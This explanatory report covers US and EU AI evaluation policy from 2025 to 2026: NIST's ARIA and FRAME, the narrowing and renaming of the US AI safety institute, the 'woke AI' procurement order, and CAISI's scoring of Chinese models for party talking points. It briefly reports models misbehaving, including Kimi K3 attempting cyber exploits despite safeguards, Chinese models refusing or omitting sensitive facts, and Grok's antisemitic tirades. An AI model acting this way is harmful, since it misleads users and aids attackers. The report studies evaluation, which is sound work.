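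*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes an attempt to build the missing infrastructure outside government, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. In FRAME's "testing sandbox", large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely on realistic tasks and describe what they did. Its "metrics hub" turns those accounts into indicators that organisations can compare. Schwartz and Waters want to measure the variety in how people use AI, which benchmark designers try to remove.

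Organisations that sponsor FRAME's trials would share the cost of testing without having to reveal their own data. Schwartz and Waters want to learn, among other things, who consistently benefits from a system and who takes on new risks, which is close to a question about discrimination. But sponsors will presumably influence which systems and harms FRAME studies. In March 2026, FRAME was still developing both parts.

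ARIA continued after Schwartz and Waters left. Their former colleagues published the pilot report in November 2025, and NIST's *Search Publications by* page for Amironesei lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. A month earlier, NIST had asked for comments on a four-stage method for organisations to use in designing their own AI assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). So NIST was still developing and explaining such methods, though these publications let the organisation doing the testing choose which harms to test for.

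The US institute also continued its frontier work. It tested Chinese models, and NIST has reported another joint exercise with the UK institute, after both had been renamed. In March 2026 NIST announced a research collaboration on evaluating AI in practical use, including its effects on productivity, and listed a contact address at the institute. This brought the institute somewhat closer to ARIA's subject, but measuring productivity shows a benefit of AI and doesn't show who is harmed.

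Official testing of frontier models has become more secretive. The 2024 reports at least explained which tasks the models attempted and how evaluators scored them. The Trump administration has since declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September 2026 agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

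### The evaluation platform of July 2026

NIST's newest programme returns to testing models without their users. The AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched on 24 July, runs models on data that their developers have never seen, so a model cannot score well just because the test questions were in its training material. One group of participants supplies datasets and tasks, and another supplies models. NIST plans to name each model and publish its scores with a measure of uncertainty, which ARIA's pilot scores lacked.

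The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. The tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. NIST hopes to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets or fields.

The platform could still be useful for studying discrimination, because it lets organisations offer sensitive data without publishing it. A bank could supply past loan applications, a kind of record the institute cannot get from developers, and ask NIST to compare a model's errors for men and women. This comparison would not show how loan officers use the model's advice. NIST would need something like ARIA's field tests for that. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, and lending records are unlikely to be among the easiest because of their privacy and legal problems.

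## How did the US remit change between 2025 and late 2026?

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which ended the AI tasks Biden had given NIST but did not abolish the US institute, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Over the next 22 months, the administration renamed the institute twice and rewrote its instructions, removing mention of discrimination and adding the political slant of Chinese models. The institute's tests changed less, although in June 2026 officials reportedly restricted what it could publish about them.

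| | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Instructions on discriminatory bias | A promise of guidance for regulators; encouragement to outside partners to study it | None |
| Instructions on ideological bias | None | A request to outside partners to reduce it; tests of Chinese models for party talking points |
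| Tests | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, safeguards | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry; comparisons of Chinese and American models |
| Publication | Detailed reports on two American models | Some research and assessments of Chinese models, despite a reported order to pause |
| Leadership | Its own director | The head of NIST, as acting director |

### The new consortium agreement

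The revocation kept an election promise. In their 2024 platform, quoted in The National, Republicans said that Biden's order "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on AI and promised development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". In late January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order also started a review of existing AI policies and set a 180-day deadline for a national plan, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

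For a few weeks it looked as if the institute might close. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. Later that month, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, choosing people still on probation. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new. Meyer quoted three advocates who opposed the cuts. They argued that the institute helped industry, watched for nuclear and biological risks and kept the US ahead of China, but none mentioned discrimination.

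In early March, NIST sent the members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement. In the earlier version, NIST had strongly encouraged them to contribute technical work on discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly concerning gender, race, age and economic inequality. That was a more explicit request for work on discriminatory bias than anything in the institute's own goals. In the new version, NIST left "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" out of the skills it expected of members and asked them instead to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", a phrase that partly repeats the Republican platform.

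Biometric Update described this as an instruction to scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, describes a narrower change, to the list of skills, which is probably closer to the text because Smith quotes Wired's original report. The agreement applied to outside partners. The institute's own published tests had not covered discrimination, so it had no such tests to cancel. FedScoop noted in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is unclear how much work the partners had to cancel.

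Smith, who directs a programme on responsible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that fairness research is science and that calling it ideological is itself a political position. Smith and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Its replies to varieties other than standard American and British English were 9% worse on comprehension, 25% worse on demeaning content and 15% worse on condescension. In a separate study of image generators, women appeared in 16% of pictures of financial analysts, although they hold about 44% of those jobs in the US.

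Some of these measurements are harder to dismiss as ideology than others. A chatbot that misunderstands speakers of Indian English is a worse product for them, regardless of anyone's politics. It takes more judgement to decide whether a reply is condescending or whether an image generator should match the workforce as it is. The new agreement dropped fairness altogether, although an administration worried about ideology could have kept the comprehension tests and argued about the rest.

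Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reports that by April the directive had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners. The directive raised questions about how politics might affect evaluations at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

### The search for "harmful bias"

Pressure also came from outside the government. On 7 March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, asked NIST for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The request covered every communication between the institute and consortium members, and every other institute document, that contained any of several terms, including "misinformation", "disinformation", "harmful bias" and words beginning with "homogeniz" (Alliance Defending Freedom, 2025). It also covered any document in which "bias" appeared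 in the same paragraph as "AI", "model" or "systems".

The group seems to have taken some of these terms from NIST's generative AI profile, which lists "harmful bias and homogenization" as one of twelve risks. The search would therefore have caught ordinary technical work on discrimination, such as an email about whether a hiring model gives women lower scores.

Alliance Defending Freedom's *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers* (2025) explains that the group made its request to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed developers to favour some ideas over others. One of the group's lawyers said that officials "may have been seeking to silence conservative viewpoints". The request also cited a 2024 report by Republican-led House committees on AI and censorship.

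The records request included no example of the institute suppressing anyone's speech. It came in the same month as the new agreement, too late to have caused a change NIST had already been preparing. But it shows how risky the word "bias" had become for the institute, because staff who used it in an email could now expect hostile lawyers to read the message, whichever kind of bias they meant. The worry behind the request had some basis, since an agency that depends on companies' goodwill can still influence them, and a company may treat voluntary guidance as an order. But that is a better argument for publishing what the institute asks of companies, so the public can check for pressure, than for ending research on discrimination.

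### Lutnick's six tasks

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it new instructions on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". He gave no examples, and the institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

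Lutnick assigned the institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, six tasks:

- Develop guidelines for securing AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
- Compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and study how widely people adopt foreign systems.
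- Look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control).
- Work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations.
- Represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology.

The institute's national security evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" sounds like a scientific criterion that would exclude speculation, and loss of control fits it poorly because in mid-2025 much of the concern was still about future systems. Discrimination was excluded because the risks had to concern national security, not because it couldn't be demonstrated. The UK institute had demonstrated a large difference in career advice using a few invented teenagers.

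The institute's testing role changed little. It had already tested models for biology and hacking, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* noted that its work on guidance, testing and evaluation would continue. The duty to oppose foreign regulation and the emphasis on adversaries' systems were new. Because of that emphasis, the remit now covered a kind of ideological bias, but only in other countries' models.

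### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. In it, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The edit would change the advice companies receive but not their legal duties. The instruction did not mention fairness, so NIST could have followed it and still advised companies to manage harmful bias, though after the March agreement few staff would have taken the omission as encouragement to do so.

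The plan gave the US institute the more specific job of studying frontier models from China for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and publishing the evaluations "as appropriate". The administration thus removed misinformation from the general framework while assigning the institute to look for propaganda in Chinese models. It had a reason to treat the two differently, since American companies have free-speech rights against their own government and a foreign state that shapes a chatbot's answers does not. However, a false answer affects the reader in the same way whichever country the model comes from.

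The institute published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, and tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST also reports a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI.

### The consortium drops "safety"

In May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST said the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote American AI technology. FedScoop traced the change to a recommendation in the Action Plan.

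One of the consortium's six new task groups is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and resistance to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Despite the group's name, NIST's description of it does not mention discrimination. It does mention misinformation, a word the White House had told NIST to remove from the framework ten months earlier.

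Two other groups continue earlier work. One is developing tools for people who annotate conversations in ARIA, and the other, which NIST restarted, covers chemical and biological security. The remaining three deal with testing standards, evaluation methods and documentation. None of the six is devoted to fairness, although the consortium's founding notice asked for members with expertise in it.

### The order to pause reports

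In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director of the institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.

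On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Those agencies would decide which models it covered, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Cyberattacks had been one of the institute's main testing areas since 2024. But Lutnick's statement had assigned it only unclassified evaluations, so once the government classified this work, other agencies were better placed to lead it.

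A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how well a model hacks could help a criminal choose which model to use.

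Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of that case but objected to the pause. In a letter of 26 June, he praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's published reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

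The institute still published some assessments after the reported order. NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after the order, on 16 June. In July the US and UK institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. Because both models were Chinese, these assessments do not show whether the institute could still have published an unflattering report on an American one.

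Even the search for Chinese propaganda became less visible. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that the institute's latest evaluations no longer included findings on content manipulation. Khanna called this a critical gap and asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for it. The Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" allowed the administration to withhold such findings, but by then it had apparently stopped publishing on the only kind of bias it had added to the institute's remit.

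### "Super intelligence" and the White House

The institute's second director of 2026, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Transformer reported hearing that the institute would play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary testing standards. Outsiders could not check what that role was because the White House had still not released the framework it finished in August, as CBS News reported.

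The US institute's next change of name had nothing to do with testing and came after Trump issued an order on 29 September 2026. He told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", on the grounds that the new words better captured the technology's promise and rapid progress. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the change to Trump's complaint, at the launch of the Action Plan, that he did not like the name "artificial anything".

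The institute does not specialise in extreme future risks, although its name suggests it does, since researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The six tasks on its web page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

In November, the Associated Press reported that the institute now answered informally to a White House office, which raised the question of its independence. ABC News wrote in its version of the story that critics feared the administration might alter or soften the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to set policy. Supporters of the arrangement hoped it would bring more attention and money.

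Neither side had evidence yet of what the arrangement would do. The report gave no example of an altered finding, and no new money had arrived. Burns's dismissal and the reported pause on publication, both months earlier, are better evidence of political control. The institute had never been legally independent of the president, but in 2024 it had published detailed results that outsiders could check.

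In a statement, the White House cited its new Super Intelligence Force, a risk report Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and the goal of continued American leadership. In September, Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would monitor it.

### Did narrowing protect the institute?

The institute survived, although Meyer thought in February 2025 that it was "effectively done for". The narrower remit may have helped, because it let Lutnick present the institute as a reversal of Biden's policy while keeping it inside NIST and preserving most of its testing. It also gave both parties a reason to defend the institute, since Budd and Khanna each argued that the country needed its work on Chinese models. Fewer Republicans would probably have defended a body known for research on discrimination.

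But Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, before the institute's remit was narrowed, and might have kept the institute anyway. ARIA also gives reason for doubt, since it continued under the same president in the same agency. However, ARIA had not measured discrimination and attracted much less political attention, so its survival doesn't prove that a bias programme would have survived too.

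The institute's troubles in 2026 arose from its security work, so narrowing its remit did not protect it. Burns lost the job over a connection with Anthropic, not over anything to do with bias. The NSA and the Treasury had a much stronger claim to cyber testing than to research on hiring software. The institute had apparently tested the technology days before the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Transformer concluded that the institute "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined".

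The new remit did not bring much money. Transformer put the institute's resources for 2026 at about $15 million: its usual $10 million plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK institute had several times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, has told lawmakers that the US institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

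A law would protect the institute better than changing what it studies. On the day Trump signed his June 2026 order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a draft bill ready, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which included a section on the institute (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). According to Transformer, the draft would authorise $100 million for the institute, move it out of NIST and have it license the auditors of frontier models. Most Democrats objected to the draft's provision overriding state AI laws, and their opposition left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

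## How does the US government measure ideological bias in AI models?

The US government still works on "bias" in AI, but mostly in the ideological sense, and it treats Chinese and American models differently. The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, has itself tested Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). For models that federal agencies buy, the government mostly relies on documents from the sellers. CAISI does not appear to have published any test of American models for American political slant.

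### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan. In the order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. But it had an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Agencies may therefore buy only large language models that follow two principles:

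- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

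The word "intentionally" makes the neutrality principle hard to test, because a model's answers can show a slant but not whether anyone intended it. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), some studies have found that models give left-of-centre answers to certain policy questions, but AI scholars see no proof that any company designed a major chatbot to favour liberals.

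Trump's order defines DEI broadly, covering ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as well as the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs. The definition also includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so ideological bias, as the order uses the idea, partly overlaps with discriminatory bias.

The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three are common complaints from the right. Trump did not mention the chatbot Grok, which had produced antisemitic tirades earlier that month. Days after those tirades, as Michigan Public noted, Grok's developer, Elon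 Musk's xAI, won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

The White House budget office (OMB) had 120 days to turn the principles into instructions for agencies. It published them on 11 December, about three weeks late, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask sellers for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. OMB gives the example of a set of "prompt pairs" on political topics.

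OMB did not set a standard test or a passing score for ideological bias. It repeated the neutrality principle but omitted the words "such as DEI". The guidance does not cover how agencies develop general methods for testing AI, so it gave CAISI no instructions for measuring ideological bias. The guidance will expire after two years unless OMB extends it.

In the online publication Lawfare, Merve Hickok criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Hickok (2026) is right that a seller has little reason to look hard for slant that could lose it a contract. A seller that fails to correct a violation may also have to pay for removing its model. But there is also a good reason for leniency, since a compulsory federal test of neutrality would give officials a lot of influence over what chatbots tell people about politics.

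The General Services Administration (GSA) gives agencies some test results through its AI platform, USAi. GSA's chief information officer, Shive, told FedScoop that USAi shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores, based on a mix of NIST controls and commercial tools. CAISI has since agreed to support USAi's evaluations. A single "bias score" helps buyers only if they know which kind of bias it measures.

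### The DeepSeek test

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured capabilities or security, but CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models.

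The narrative test used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The models answered in their own words, in English and Chinese. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers instead of through the company's online service. The test therefore measured what the models had learned, without any filter that DeepSeek adds to its app, so the results may understate the censorship app users encounter.

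The percentages behind the ratio are small. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. V3.1's score was about twice as high as theirs in English and at least four times as high in Chinese. If CAISI put all 190 questions to the models in each language, the English difference is equivalent to about four to six answers full of CCP talking points, so a few disputed grades could change it noticeably. The Chinese difference is equivalent to about 17 to 19, which is harder to attribute to grading.

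### Scoring one question

CAISI explained its measure more fully with its next evaluation. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. As a formula:

score = average over all questions of (talking points the answer agrees with ÷ talking points listed for the question) × 100

Suppose the question is "What caused the famine in China between 1959 and 1961?" and evaluators have listed four misleading talking points:

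1. Bad weather was the main cause.
2. The Soviet Union caused the famine by demanding repayment of China's debts.
3. Foreign historians invented the high death toll.
4. Party leaders changed their policies as soon as they learned of the hunger.

One model's answer blames the food shortage on floods, drought and Soviet debt collectors. It scores 50% because it agrees with two of the four talking points. Another model's answer says that officials exaggerated harvests and the state took too much grain, and that bad weather then made the shortage worse. It scores 0% because it doesn't make the weather the main cause. An answer that Chinese officials long blamed the weather but most historians blame government policy should also score 0%, because it reports the talking point without agreeing with it. A grader who only searched for the words "bad weather" would score the last two answers incorrectly.

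If the model that scored 50% scores 0% on three other questions, its average is 12.5%, about the same as V3.1's score in Chinese. The average would be the same if two of the four answers each agreed with a quarter of the talking points and the other two agreed with none. A score of 12% could therefore come from a few very slanted answers or from many slightly slanted ones, and it doesn't mean that 12% of the answers were propaganda.

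A model that refuses to discuss the famine scores 0% by this formula because it agrees with no talking points, although refusal is the most obvious form of censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) measured refusals directly and distinguished requests that all major models refuse, such as requests for hacking methods, from political questions that only Chinese models refuse. Omissions cause a similar problem, because an account of the famine that never mentioned government policy could mislead a reader badly and still score 0%. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, describes Chinese models that gave shorter answers, disputed the question's premise or left out key information.

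### Kimi and the later evaluations

CAISI repeated the narrative test in November 2025 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, adding Spanish and Arabic. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so Kimi's 26% isn't comparable with V3.1's 12%. GPT-5 was the only American model in the comparison.

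CAISI's later reports on Chinese models do not include a narrative test:

| Model | Published | What CAISI reported | CCP narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capabilities, cost, security, adoption | Tested in English and Chinese |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capabilities, adoption | Tested in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capabilities, cost | No results |
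| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capabilities, security, safeguards | No results |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber capabilities and safeguards, with the UK institute | No results |

Lack of time may explain the omission for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model, and the way Moonshot hosted it limited which cyber tests the institutes could run. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, from hacking to mathematics, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages.

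CAISI may have run the test without publishing the results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the institute tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release but didn't publish the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. Secrecy is harder to justify for this test than for tests of hacking ability, because a criminal would gain little from a list of the falsehoods a chatbot repeats.

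### What the scores can show

The scores are good evidence that some Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims more often than American models, and that the language of the question affects the answers. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites similar findings from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai, in which R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then. The model often answered sensitive questions with standard government wording.

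Results can still vary a lot with the questions. In January 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that DeepSeek repeated official Chinese positions. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) describes how a researcher who tested DeepSeek at about the same time got it to contradict those positions on several sensitive topics. CAISI asks every model the same questions, which is an advantage here.

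The scores do not show why a model repeats a claim. DeepSeek may have trained its model to follow Chinese censorship rules, or the model may have learned from Chinese text that censors had already filtered. Kimi's much higher score in Chinese fits either explanation. American products have a similar weakness. NewsGuard found that chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English. Microsoft presumably did not intend Copilot to help the CCP, but the chatbot supported a false story about a petition against Taiwan's president by citing a site that French investigators had linked to Chinese state media employees.

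A model's bias score may not apply to products that other companies build from it. *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reported that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese state's influence. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) described a model that researchers had derived from one of DeepSeek's. The original model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the derived model's answer was that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

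CAISI also did not measure whether anyone believed the answers, which would have required an experiment like the UK institute's study of political persuasion.

Eric Hartford, who develops AI models, called the DeepSeek evaluation a political "hit piece". His main complaints in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* are that CAISI did not test American models for American bias and used private benchmarks that outsiders could not check. Hartford was wrong that CAISI left out other open models, because it included gpt-oss. His complaint about American bias is fair, because a low score shows that GPT-5 rarely repeats the CCP's claims but doesn't measure how it describes American elections or wars. Developers can't train their models on private questions, but outsiders also can't check whether the evaluators chose reasonable talking points.

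### Measuring political slant and discrimination

Researchers can measure political slant in American models in several ways. They can give a model an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of different groups of voters. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but a multiple-choice survey forces the model to take positions it might avoid in conversation. They can also ask people from different parties to rate the model's ordinary answers for slant. This measures how users see the model, but the results depend on who the raters are.

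The prompt pairs that OMB suggested are closer to a controlled experiment. A tester might ask for a speech by a senator who wants more immigration, then for one by a senator who wants less. The tester would compare how often the model refuses, how many warnings it adds and how persuasive each speech is. If the model writes one speech without objection but responds to the other request with a lecture, it is treating the two sides unequally.

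Tests for discriminatory bias often use the same design, but change a person's sex or race instead of a political position. In the UK institute's career-advice experiment, which varied social class, the gap between richer and poorer teenagers in how often the model recommended diplomacy was:

93% − 13% = 80 percentage points

Researchers can also compare how well a system works for different groups. Genevieve Smith cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that facial recognition was much less accurate for Black women in particular. In their study of English dialects, Smith and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies contained more stereotypes when users did not write in standard American or British English. A test that changes only the user's name would miss this problem, because the dialect stays the same.

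| | What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator records | What counts as unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP narratives | The model or the language | Share of misleading talking points the answer agrees with | Agreement with none |
| Political slant | The political side in a request | Refusals, warnings, persuasiveness | Equal treatment of both sides, or accuracy |
| Discriminatory bias | A person's sex, race or class | Advice, scores, error rates | No difference, unless the trait is relevant |

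### The same measurement problem?

In the order, Trump complained that a model refused to celebrate white people's achievements but complied for other races. To find that fault, a tester has to make the same request several times, change only the race and compare the results. This is a standard test for discrimination, and the tester could use it just as easily to find out whether a model gives Black applicants worse career advice. Testing with pairs of political prompts takes the same skills: writing matched prompts, repeating them often enough to allow for random variation, and checking that graders agree.

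The administration's concern for accuracy also supports part of Smith's case. Four months before the order, Smith criticised NIST's March 2025 agreement with its outside partners and argued that unequal performance makes AI a worse product. An image generator that shows far too few women among financial analysts is inaccurate in much the same way as one that draws Vikings of the wrong race. But correcting the pictures might count as manipulating "sexual representation", which the order includes in DEI. Brookings asked what the ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice, and a developer could reasonably be unsure whether it covers this correction.

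A grader can find a CCP talking point in a single answer, but discrimination may be visible only across many answers. Advice to study history looks sensible until it is compared with the answers given to richer teenagers, who all hear about diplomacy. Discrimination can also harm people who never see the model's output, such as applicants screened by a biased hiring tool, whereas propaganda misleads the person who reads it.

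Discrimination and political slant also need different standards. The usual standard for discrimination is that people who differ only in sex or race should get the same result, though a doctor may have good reason to treat men and women differently. With political slant, treating both sides equally can conflict with accuracy. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, asked Michigan Public whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as politically charged. If it does, a model that gives both sides equal weight will fail the truth-seeking principle.

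The administration argues that DEI replaces truth with "preferred outcomes", so work to make models fairer can itself introduce bias. This is a serious objection to some corrections. Google, for example, had to apologise after its image generator produced ethnically diverse Vikings. The objection is much weaker when applied to measuring a gap, since a researcher can report that a chatbot understands speakers of Indian English less well without proposing a remedy. The administration also treats foreign propaganda as a security problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This gives CAISI a reason to test Chinese models first, but the federal purchasing order covers ideological bias in any model an agency buys, wherever it comes from.

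Neutrality on American politics is probably the hardest of these standards to define, and the government relies on the sellers' own tests for it more than for the others. Difficulty of measurement therefore does not explain why the administration kept ideological bias on its agenda but removed discrimination from the institute's instructions.

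## Does EU law let one office cover both discrimination and frontier risk?

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over both discrimination and frontier risk, though far more over frontier risk. It enforces a law, the AI Act, so no minister can remove a subject from its remit by announcement, as Peter Kyle did in Britain. But the Act leaves most hiring and credit software, where much discrimination occurs, to national authorities. The office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but the main rules on hiring and credit software will not apply until December 2027.

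### How the AI Act divides the work

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI. During the negotiations, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The final law therefore has two largely separate parts, and discrimination falls mostly under the part about particular uses.

That part covers "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. According to the page, people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether a job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* requires public authorities that use such systems, and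 organisations that use them to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, to first assess the effect on fundamental rights.

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, supervise most of these systems. Equality bodies and other organizations that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through these authorities.

The newer part covers the models themselves. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Office alone supervises these duties.

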